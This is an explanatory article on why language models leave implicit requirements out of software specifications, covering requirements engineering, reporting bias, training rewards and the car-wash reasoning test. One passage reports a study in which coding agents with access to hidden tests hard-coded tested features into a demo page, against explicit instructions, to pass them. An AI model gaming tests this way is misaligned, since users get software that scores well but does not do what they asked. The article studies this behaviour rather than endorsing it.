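# Why language models miss implicit requirements when they write software specifications

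## Implicit requirements and how designers infer them

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which analysts work out what a program has to do. They talk to clients, study the place where the software will run, and record these requirements in a specification, written as prose, a diagram or logical formulas. Clients name the features they want and trust the builder to know the rest, as someone ordering a kitchen trusts the fitter to leave room for the oven door to open.

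Language models, programs that generate text and code from a written request, now do much of the work of writing software specifications, and they often don't fill in what the client left out. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what was missing and how well people handle the same gaps.

### Requirement, specification and domain knowledge

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave distinguished "requirement" from "specification", near synonyms in ordinary speech, in a series of papers in the 1990s. The best known is "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). The University of Waterloo's course page *Terminology* summarises their definitions. A requirement is something the customer wants to be true of the world. Domain knowledge is what is true of the world with or without the software. A specification describes desired behaviour that a programmer can implement directly.

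One condition ties the three together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call it the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

DOM, SPEC ⊨ REQ

The sign ⊨ means "entails". If the domain knowledge is true and the software does everything in the specification, the requirement must hold. Zave has written that the framework also establishes what counts as successfully completing requirements work, which is otherwise hard to define.

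*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never outnumber payments. The software can't enforce this directly because it receives no signal when a person enters. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock and unlock the barrier. But the turnstile's mechanism ensures that pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. It also ensures that nobody can push a locked barrier. The software can therefore meet the requirement by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. The zoo's requirement mentions neither pushes nor locks, so a designer could not have written this specification without knowing how the turnstile works.

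A false assumption about the domain can do as much damage as a missing one. The braking logic of the Airbus A320 relied on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, the tyres can ride on a film of water, so the plane can move without its wheels turning. The software can then meet its specification and still endanger the people on board. According to van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, the false assumption may have caused a serious incident during a landing in the rain at Warsaw.

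### What a clinic leaves unsaid

Suppose a clinic asks for a system in which "patients can view test results online and staff can update records". A developer specifies that any logged-in patient who asks for a result receives it. This specification satisfies the Zave–Jackson condition, since patients can view test results online, but it also lets them view each other's results. Nobody listed confidentiality as a requirement, and the condition only tests a specification against listed requirements.

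Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, start from the text of the request instead. For a requirement sentence R, let W(R) be everything that a competent software architect would have to assume or satisfy in order to implement R correctly, and let E(R) be the part of this that appears in R. The hidden assumptions are the remainder:

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

Singh and colleagues distinguish hidden assumptions from ambiguity and vagueness, where the sentence states the proposition but allows conflicting readings or lacks precision. A hidden assumption is not stated at all, so no word in the sentence shows where it is missing. What counts as a hidden assumption also varies by field, and a single sentence can hide assumptions about speed, security and operating conditions.

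The definition is useful, but W(R) combines requirements that should be kept separate. In two of the examples that Singh and colleagues give, "patient data" implies an audit trail (a log of who did what to the data) and compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, while "quickly" implies a response within 200 milliseconds for 1,000 simultaneous users. An architect who knows American healthcare could infer the privacy obligation without being told, but nobody could infer the 200-millisecond limit, because a different clinic might accept a full second.

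So the clinic's silences need sorting by what would settle them:

| Question the request leaves open | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| May a patient open another patient's results? | Implicit requirement | Medical confidentiality: no |
| May a patient alter a result? | Implicit requirement | The purpose of a test result: no |
| Does the system log who changed a record? | Implicit requirement | Clinical and legal practice: yes |
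| Does a result appear at once, or after a doctor has read it? | Client choice | The clinic's policy |
| Does the patient get an email when a result arrives? | Client choice | The clinic's preference |
| Does "staff" include the receptionist? | Ambiguous wording | What the clinic meant |
| Are "records" medical notes, or also addresses and phone numbers? | Ambiguous wording | What the clinic meant |

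An implicit requirement is something the software must do or prevent that the request does not state but that follows from the request and domain knowledge. Domain knowledge includes the norms of a field as well as its facts. A client choice is a detail that domain knowledge cannot settle, so a designer can learn it only by asking. Ambiguous wording is a phrase in the request that has more than one reasonable reading. A request with any of these gaps is underspecified, meaning that several incompatible systems would fit it.

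Only an implicit requirement can fairly be called missed. Two designers who know clinics well, working independently and without speaking to the client, will both write that patients see only their own results. They may well differ on email notices, but neither will have overlooked a requirement, because neither the request nor the domain settles the question. A designer who picks an answer without saying so has made an unsupported assumption, a behaviour that neither source justifies. That is also a fault, but the remedy is to ask the client, and more knowledge of medicine would not have helped. A designer who reads "staff" too broadly has misread a word in the request.

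The categories overlap somewhat, but it makes more sense to count a gap as an implicit requirement whenever domain knowledge leaves only one answer, even if the wording is also ambiguous. Plurals are a known source of ambiguity in requirements, and "patients can view test results" could literally give every patient every result. Anyone who knows what a clinic is would reject that reading, so confidentiality counts as an implicit requirement. The classification also depends on the country, because where the law sets when patients must receive their results, the clinic can't choose the timing. The table is only a sample, and the full set of access rules behind this one sentence is much longer.

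### Why clients leave things out

Most of what clients omit is tacit knowledge, which people use without stating it and often without noticing that they have it. This is usually harmless. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that tacit knowledge spares people from spelling everything out if they share a background. But software developers often don't share the client's background. *Common Sense Knowledge, Ontology and Text Mining for Implicit Requirements* (2021) attributes implicit requirements to this gap in knowledge and to software companies moving into fields that are new to them.

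Customers leave requirements unstated for different reasons. *Unknown knowns* (2011) distinguishes those who deliberately withhold something to gain an advantage from those who don't realise that what they know is worth mentioning. Others try to explain but can't find the words, or don't know that they have the knowledge. The clinic's manager presumably knows about confidentiality and could explain it in a sentence, but it seems too obvious to mention.

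Ship surveyors are a harder case. When DNV, a company that certifies vessels, was replacing the software its surveyors use, its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and then ran user tests every two or three months. They still built a chat function that surveyors ignored because they preferred to phone a colleague. Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, followed surveyors at work for over 80 hours and found that the surveyors simplified their job when they talked about it. In practice, they relied on gut feeling and kept changing the order of work to suit the ship. When the developers lacked information, they often relied on their own logic instead of asking a surveyor.

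### How designers fill the gaps

Much of what an experienced designer adds comes from systems they have seen before. A clinic's website resembles an online bank, where many people log in and nobody may read another customer's account. Researchers have tried to put this kind of analogy on paper. Van Lamsweerde describes Jackson's "problem frames", general patterns such as a machine that controls a device on an operator's commands, which designers can match to the case in front of them. The match is seldom perfect, and real systems tend to combine several patterns, so somebody still has to notice where the analogy breaks down. (Banks do not have to decide whether a doctor should see a statement before the customer does.)

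Asking what could go wrong, and for whom, finds gaps that analogy misses. Obstacle analysis does this systematically. Designers take a statement that the design relies on, negate it, and look for circumstances that would make the negation true. Van Lamsweerde applies it to a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this means the driver wants to set off. But the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, which is very likely to happen on a hot day, so the designers have to rule out this case or choose another signal, such as a button. For the clinic, the statement to negate is "only the patient and those treating them see a result". A patient could change a number in the web address to see someone else's result, or a curious receptionist could look up a neighbour's. How far to take the analysis is a matter of judgement. Security work has to consider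 people with bad intentions, but van Lamsweerde leaves open whether a handbrake controller should account for car thieves.

Designers also draw on standards. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, treats completeness as a mark of good requirements. This gives designers a reason to look for gaps, but those designing software for a clinic have to fill them from health law and medical practice. Singh and colleagues observe that automated checks against such standards mostly catch badly written requirements and do little to find missing ones.

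Modern Analyst's *Revealing Invisible Requirements* recommends two techniques that take less effort. One is to check boundary values. For example, if shipping costs $5.95 on orders under $100 and 6 percent on orders over $100, the shipping price for an order of exactly $100 is undefined. The other is to draw the requirements as a diagram, because a missing arrow is easier to spot than a missing sentence. Arora (2019) provides some evidence for diagrams. It found that domain models, which map the concepts of a field and how they relate, are more than four times as sensitive to requirements that are missing outright as to requirements that lack detail. It was still an open question whether analysts could make use of this sensitivity.

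Designers have to get everything else from the client, usually in an interview, where the analyst's confusion can be useful. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, staged 34 interviews in which one analyst questioned customers about software they wanted. They collected 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous. Asking about such a remark often brought out something the customer hadn't thought to mention. For example, one request made sense only once the analyst learned that some towns fine people who sort their recycling wrongly. In interviews with experts in fields outside computing, 61% of the ambiguities led to tacit knowledge about the customer's field, while in those with computer scientists, 59% led to an unstated requirement. Ferrari and colleagues did the classifying themselves and offer the figures only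 as illustration.

They acknowledge that the method can miss plausible misunderstandings. An analyst who misunderstands a remark in a plausible way feels no confusion, and so asks nothing. The wrong reading then goes into the specification unless a later remark happens to conflict with it.

### How much human analysts miss

Analysts miss a great deal when their findings are checked against a full list. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2024) pooled ten studies with 134 participants, most of them master's students. Typically, a participant interviewed a client for 30 minutes and then had 90 minutes to write a report on either a familiar subject, instant messaging, or an unfamiliar one, battery recycling. The people playing the client had trained to answer from a checklist. Each subject had a little over fifty concepts, processes and requirements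 to find, and on average the students identified about half.

Some of the loss happened after the interview. In the last two studies, participants listened to a recording that mentioned every item, then answered a questionnaire instead of writing a report. Their scores rose dramatically. Aranda and colleagues conclude that analysts remember many things they fail to write down. The recording may also have helped, because participants didn't have to think of the right questions to ask. Even so, a gap in a document doesn't necessarily mean its author was unaware of the missing item.

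*Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2024) compared students and professionals with different amounts of experience and found that the more experienced analysts were only slightly more effective overall. In an unfamiliar field, no kind of experience made a difference. In a familiar one, years of interviewing had a strong positive effect, while total years in the profession had a moderate negative one. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru, novices with structured questions drawn from an existing model of the domain did better than experienced analysts without them, which suggests that a good checklist can help more than experience.

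Interviewers also leave some of their planned questions unasked. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) had 22 graduate students with industry experience write their own interview scripts after an hour of training. They covered 69% of their scripted questions. Another 21 had no training but used an AI system that wrote the script, ticked off topics during the conversation and suggested follow-ups on demand. They covered 86%, though across fewer topics (9.6 on average, against 14.5). The groups also differed in training, so we can't tell from the gap how much the AI contributed.

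These figures are the closest we have to a human baseline, but they fit the clinic example only loosely. They measure how much an analyst learns from a client who is there to answer questions. None of these studies gave designers a single sentence like the clinic's and counted the implicit requirements they inferred from it. The studies do show that human experts don't reliably catch every requirement.

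### Language models, prompts and coding agents

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text and code, much of it from the web and all of it from before some cut-off date. They then tune it by training it on instructions paired with good answers and by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as the clinic's sentence. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands and write software over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) expect engineers to put more of their effort into stating and checking requirements as agents make code cheaper to produce.

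Breaux and Singhal also expect models to do poorly wherever tacit knowledge matters, because needs that nobody has spoken or written down are unlikely to be in the training data, and models answer questions less accurately when few documents cover the subject. They do not test this prediction on requirements. The argument fits the ship surveyors, whose gut feeling was never written into any manual, but it fits the clinic much less well. Laws, textbooks and hospital policies discuss medical confidentiality at length, so a model whose specification lets patients read each other's results was almost certainly trained on many statements of the rule.

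## How training can teach a model to leave the obvious out

A model may see a rule stated many times in training and still leave it out of a specification. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and people seldom write down what everyone involved already knows. Later training could correct this, but it often relies on automated tests, which rarely cover a requirement that nobody stated.

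### What next-token prediction rewards

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible over the training text:

Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives that token based on the tokens before it. The sum increases as the model gives a higher probability to what the writer put next. No term depends on whether the writer forgot something.

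Suppose a context c occurs N(c) times in the training text, and a continuation y follows it N(c, y) times. This context adds Σ N(c, y) log p(y | c) to the total, summed over all continuations y, and that amount is largest when

p(y | c) = N(c, y) / N(c)

The ideal model therefore continues a text in each possible way as often as human writers did.

If a model's training text had 1,000 short descriptions of patient portals, and 50 of them said that patients see only their own results, a model that fitted the text perfectly would include that rule in 5% of the short descriptions it wrote. If the software running the model always picked the most likely continuation, the rule would never appear. If the same text also had 200 questions about whether one patient may open another's results, and the answer to 198 of them was no, the model would answer no 99% of the time. It could state the rule almost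 perfectly when asked and still leave it out of nearly every specification, because the two probabilities belong to different contexts and the training objective never compares them.

These numbers are invented, and real training is messier. Most long passages occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. The derivation shows what pretraining pushes a model towards, but we need measurements to know how often an actual model omits a rule.

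### Reporting bias

People leave out the obvious on a large scale. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". American motorcycles crashed roughly 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled, yet plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

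Gordon and Van Durme attribute this partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A clinic manager who doesn't mention confidentiality to a developer is following this principle. But they also suggest that people state unsurprising things they care about, and that the bias varies by genre. Privacy policies spell out confidentiality at length, so the gap should be worst in short, casual descriptions of features.

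Text can also imply facts that it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, a news story about a fault that exposed patients' results implies that a portal should keep them private. A model might learn this rule from such stories even if no specification contained it.

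Early language models inherited reporting bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that three models had learned some trivial facts that text rarely states, but exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded from tests on colour that reporting bias inherently limits models trained only on text.

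Results from larger models soon weakened that conclusion. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, because people rarely bother to remark that a banana is yellow. For objects with a single typical colour, picking the colour that books mention most often was right 43.9% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model reached 82.3% when the prompt included five worked examples. The largest PaLM model got 53.0% with no examples and 80.8% with five. Five examples can hardly have taught PaLM the colours of 198 objects, so it probably had much of this knowledge already but didn't use it when prompted without examples.

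Scale has helped less with image captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a very large collection of web images, describe where things are in relation to each other. Negations were about as rare, since people don't usually caption a photo of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots". Larger versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained on these captions, got no better at spatial relations and barely improved at negation. Several commercial models did far better on spatial relations, but we can't tell why because their developers keep the training data secret.

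Kamath and colleagues also asked people to caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With a standard instruction, 2% of captions contained a meaningful negation, compared with 52% when the instruction asked for negations. People could have mentioned what was missing from a picture under either instruction, but the standard one gave them no reason to. Many implicit requirements are also negations, such as the rule that patients may not see each other's results. None of these experiments tested software requirements, so the claim that the same bias makes models omit them is only an inference.

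### Facts that few documents contain

Reporting bias can make a fact rare in training text even when millions of people know it. Other facts are rare because few people know them or have written them down. Breaux and Singhal's argument about tacit knowledge concerns this second kind of fact. They add that models hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods) more on subjects that training text barely covers. A model might therefore fill a gap with an unsupported assumption instead of leaving it open.

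In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on trivia questions changes with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55%. Accuracy only slightly more than doubled with a thousand times as many documents, so describing it as proportional to the count is too strong. The counts are also rough, because about 40% of the documents they checked by hand contained nothing relevant.

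To test whether the relevant documents caused the accuracy, the researchers deleted them for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. It did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. In *LUMOS* (2026), models in the OLMo 2 family correctly answered 70 to 83% of questions about facts in their training data and 33 to 44% of questions about events after training ended. Larger models recall more facts, but they still do significantly worse on rare facts than on common ones, according to the research summarised in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).

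All these tests asked for the fact directly, so they measure whether a model knows it but give little evidence of whether the model would include it in a specification without being asked. Rarity is a good explanation when a model misses a small country's rule on when to release test results, and more generally when it has trouble in unfamiliar domains, but not when it misses medical confidentiality.

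### Example code that omits a check

Models learn to write software from code as well as prose, and example code tends to be short. To keep the lesson simple, a tutorial on displaying a database record might skip checking who requested it. Nobody seems to have counted how often tutorials do this, but researchers have traced a similar omission in code that serves files.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces a short program that sends visitors files from a public folder. The program adds the requested path to the folder's location but never checks that the result is still inside the folder, so a visitor can put "../" in the request and read private files elsewhere. The oldest copy they found dates from 2010. Commenters warned about the flaw several times, but others insisted that the code was safe. They had probably tested it with web browsers, which remove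 the "../" before sending the request, so the attack appeared to fail. The pattern spread to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and to several courses. Akhoundali and colleagues found it in 1,756 projects where they could exploit it.

The researchers then asked popular chatbots for a file server, and 76 of the 80 programs had the flaw. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 still had it. They conclude that the chatbots learned the pattern from public code. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the training data. The simplest working file server also lacks the check, so a chatbot could make the mistake without learning it from public code. The clinic also needs a different check, on which patient is asking rather than which files a visitor can reach.

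*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the early coding model Codex, predicted that the model would write insecure code because its training data contained insecure code. Codex did often choose clearly insecure encryption settings.

### What test-based rewards leave out

After pretraining, developers often improve coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the others on the same task. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

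A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that task. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

Suppose two versions of the clinic's portal pass every test, but only one checks that a result belongs to the patient asking for it. Both earn a reward of 1, so they have the same advantage and the check gets no credit. The safer version could even earn a lower reward if a carelessly written test requests a result without logging in as its owner.

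Designers of training tasks have good reason to leave unstated behaviour out of the tests, because testing for it would fail good programs. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built 5,545 training tasks from open-source code. The model gets a reward of 1 or 0 from tests that it can't see. An AI agent reviews the tests and removes any requirement that the task description doesn't support, such as the exact wording of an error message. *Relic* (2026) states the principle for benchmarks: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be".

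This is fair for client choices, which no designer could guess. But implicit requirements are also missing from the description, so a strict reviewer would remove a test for patient confidentiality. If the description did mention confidentiality, the test could stay, but the model would then practise following a stated rule. Ye and colleagues don't report how many implicit requirements their review removed. Their training did raise the model's pass rate on the DeepSWE coding benchmark from 10.0% to 21.7%.

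Users often want fast programs without saying so, and training that doesn't reward speed can leave many programs slow. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 124 studies, cites an experiment in which 36.6% of a model's correct programs were slow after training that rewarded only correctness, compared with 15.0% when training also rewarded speed. The experiment shows that rewarding correctness alone left a lot of room for improvement, not that it made the programs slower than before. Only 15 of the 124 studies measured any quality they hadn't aimed to improve, so we know little about side effects on other unstated requirements.

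Tests miss stated requirements too. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write extra tests for 4,487 solutions that had passed their benchmark's own tests, and kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. By this standard, 34.4% of the solutions violated a requirement that was either stated or followed from the task and the project's documentation. When it was unclear whether the task required an implied behaviour, the researchers could attribute the failure to the task description instead of the solution, so the figure probably undercounts violations of implicit requirements. The study tested finished models, but if tests this weak supplied the reward during training, many faulty programs would earn full marks.

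While working, coding agents also neglect what tests don't cover. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had two agents rebuild a data table as a reusable library. Without access to the 222 hidden tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. When the agents could run the tests but not read them, nearly every run passed 221 or 222. But in 7 of the 12 runs with access, the agent put some of the tested features directly into a demo page instead of using the library, even though the instructions asked for reusable parts. The agent based on Claude wrote its own tests in all three runs without access and in none of the six with it. The experiment is small, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether training caused this behaviour. It does show that an agent can score well on tests while failing to deliver something the user explicitly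 requested.

Vibe coding has a similar weakness. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents revise their work in response to error messages and failing tests. A portal that shows patients each other's results may produce neither, so the agent may leave the flaw in place. The paper cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 vibe-coded applications, although that figure covers vulnerabilities of every kind.

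Human raters could reward a specification for including an unstated rule, but they would have to notice when it was missing. Many raters probably wouldn't notice, given how much analysts overlook in interviews.

Developers can add some of these obligations to the reward. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) covers missing and incorrect authorisation, among other weaknesses. But a poor check adds little. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combined test results with a scan for insecure patterns in Python code, but every program in its pilot passed the scan, so the security score couldn't be used to rank them. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), two automated security scores kept rising as a small model trained, while its performance on new tasks fell. Adding checks that ran the code worked better. For the clinic,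 such a check would have to log in as one patient and request another's results, so somebody must think of the requirement before the reward can include it.

### Complete specifications are in the data too

One objection is that training text also contains security guides, health regulations and thorough specifications written by experts. If models learn from what people write, they should learn from these too.

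They do, but the objective ties what they learn to context. Let k stand for the kind of document a model is continuing. The probability that it states a rule r after a request c is

p(r | c) = Σ p(r | k, c) p(k | c)

summed over the kinds of document. Suppose that 5% of casual descriptions and 80% of formal specifications state the confidentiality rule, and that the clinic's sentence looks like the start of a casual description with probability 0.9. The model would then state the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125. If the request clearly called for a formal specification, the probability would be 0.8. (These numbers are invented too.) Thorough documents in the training data help most when a request resembles the ones that precede them. Later training can also teach a model to answer casual requests with formal specifications, so the habits of casual writers don't have to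 carry over.

Models also don't simply reproduce the average quality of their sources. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) reports a comparison in which ChatGPT's code had 20% fewer vulnerabilities than Stack Overflow answers.

The file-server experiment offers more direct evidence that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. After the chatbots had written their first programs, Akhoundali and colleagues asked them in the same conversation to make the code secure. The number of safe programs rose from 4 to 38 out of 80, so in at least 34 conversations the chatbot could write a safe version but didn't until it was asked. The other 42 programs were still vulnerable, perhaps because the chatbot didn't recognise the flaw, which many human programmers had also missed.

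If the training data had lacked this knowledge, asking for security should have made little difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbots left out the check because their training examples did or because they failed to connect what they knew with the task. To separate these explanations, researchers need to confirm that a model knows something and then test whether it uses that knowledge.

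## When a prominent detail outweighs an unstated constraint

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 offers a simple way to study this. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. A Mastodon user put the question to ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and all four recommended walking.

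Wunderlich then tried it on a much larger group in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. Over ten attempts each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. The reasons in the wrong answers were much the same: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel.

### Why the question is a useful test

The question needs no specialist knowledge, offers only two options and takes one step of reasoning. It leaves out only one implicit requirement, that the car must be at the car wash to be washed. The distance makes the question difficult because it would normally decide whether to walk, but is irrelevant here.

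Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, connects the question to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that uses logic to reason about actions needs rules for what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Walking to the car wash moves the person and leaves the car at home, but without a rule for the car, the program can't conclude that it is still there. Almost every action leaves almost everything unchanged, so nobody can write all these rules, and the program has no principled way to pick out the few unstated facts that matter.

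Language models can learn from text that cars stay where people leave them, so nobody has to write that fact down for them. They still have to select it from everything else they have learned when it is relevant to the answer.

### Measuring the pull of the distance

A one-word answer shows which option won but not by how much. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the margin in seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can read off exact probabilities. After each question they added the word "Final:" and computed

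s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means that the model favours walking. At a score of 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

The researchers wrote three questions, about a car wash 100 metres away, a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away, and phrased each one six ways. Six of the models favoured driving on 9 of 108 prompts, and never for the car wash. Their average car-wash scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 and did not improve steadily with model size. GPT-OSS-120B was the exception. It favoured driving on 16 of its 18 prompts and had an average car-wash score of −2.4.

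Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they also varied the distance to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If a model accounted for the need to have the car at the car wash, distance would make no difference, so its car-wash scores would be negative and flat. None of the seven models showed this pattern. Their car-wash scores fell with distance much as their coffee scores did (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), but were lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average. The six failing models switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

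If c(d) is the coffee score at distance d, and δ is the effect of needing the car, the results roughly fit

s(d) = c(d) + δ

Here is the calculation at 10 metres for three of the models:

| Model | Coffee score c | Average shift δ | c + δ | Measured car-wash score | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | −10.1 | 16.6 | 12.8 | Walking |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | −2.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 | Walking |
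| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 | Driving |

The need for the car shifted both failing models further towards driving than it shifted the successful one, GPT-OSS-120B. That model answered correctly because it already had little preference for walking, even to get coffee 10 metres away.

A constraint that settled the answer would follow a different formula. Whenever the car had to be there, the score would be

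s(d) = −k

for some positive number k, whatever the value of c(d). No distance could then change the answer. When the constraint only shifts the score, a strong enough cue can always outweigh it. A shift can still be large enough to give the right answer in practice. In a similar test about carrying a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose the workable option at every distance, although their scores still varied with distance.

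Li and colleagues also tested which phrase mattered more by replacing either the distance or the goal with a blank, a vaguer phrase, or a contrary one, such as 100 kilometres for the distance or "buy a coffee" for the goal. Every kind of edit to the distance moved every model towards driving, while edits to the goal generally had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. With contrary phrases, changing the distance moved the six failing models' scores 9 to 38 times as far as changing the goal. With vaguer phrases, the ratio was only 1.2 to 19. Changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres is also a far more drastic edit than swapping a car wash for a coffee, so the sweep over distance is better evidence.

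These scores poorly predict what a model will write when it can reason first. The same researchers' broader benchmark, HOB, has 500 everyday questions that models answer in their own words. On its questions where an object has to be present, GPT-OSS-120B was right only 31.7% of the time, and in Wunderlich's test it answered the car wash question correctly in one of ten attempts. Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed all 18 scored prompts, got 78.3% on the HOB questions. The prominent detail still influences written answers. Across 19 situations that each had three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the researchers weakened the misleading detail.

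### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model may answer "drive" without taking the car into account. In Wunderlich's first run, Perplexity's Sonar model chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. A model could also answer correctly by always favouring the more cautious option.

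To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 paired questions. A small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each version. Let p_A be how often a model takes the cautious option when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it does so when the constraint has gone. The model's selectivity is

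S = p_A − p_R

A model that always takes the cautious option gets every question with a constraint right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0 because it also acts on a constraint every time there isn't one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it acted on an absent one 18% of the time, so its selectivity was 0.82. GPT-5.4 caught 92% of the constraints that applied and acted on an absent one 31% of the time, for a selectivity of 0.61. The human raters' selectivity was 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their own ratings were used to choose which questions stayed in the set. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters, by less than 0.01.

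All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Most misses were on questions like the car wash one, where something has to be physically present. The models got 73% of these right when the constraint applied, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of constraint.

Missing a requirement and adding an unsupported one are both errors in a specification. A model that required a doctor's approval for every record change would rarely miss a necessary approval, but it would fill the clinic's system with unsupported assumptions. A test that counted only missing requirements would reward that model. Automated grading can make this worse. When Li and colleagues described the original constraint to an AI grader, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on the versions where that constraint no longer applied.

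### Does the problem go beyond car washes?

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 short questions, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake. One group of questions, about objects that have to make the journey, such as a rental car due back at an agency across the street, tied for the hardest, with an average accuracy of 40%. GPT-4o got none of these right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73%. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised GPT-5.4's score on this group by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7.

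These differences amount to very few answers. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported totals imply three. That would leave 15 answers per model in each group, so a change of 6.7 points would be a single answer. Tang also had no human comparison group.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern called "salience bias", in which models give too much weight to explicit details and too little to unstated conditions. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres underwater. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. A response passes only if it identifies the problem and does not then provide a plan anyway.

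Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did. But Wu and colleagues built the set by keeping requests that a strong model had failed, so the pass rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Some responses pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway, including 21.7% of GPT-5.5's responses and 44.0% of GLM-5.1's. Mentioning a constraint evidently doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. A model making the same mistake in a specification might say in the introduction that data will be kept confidential, then write an access rule that doesn't protect it.

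### A template that worked in a short prompt

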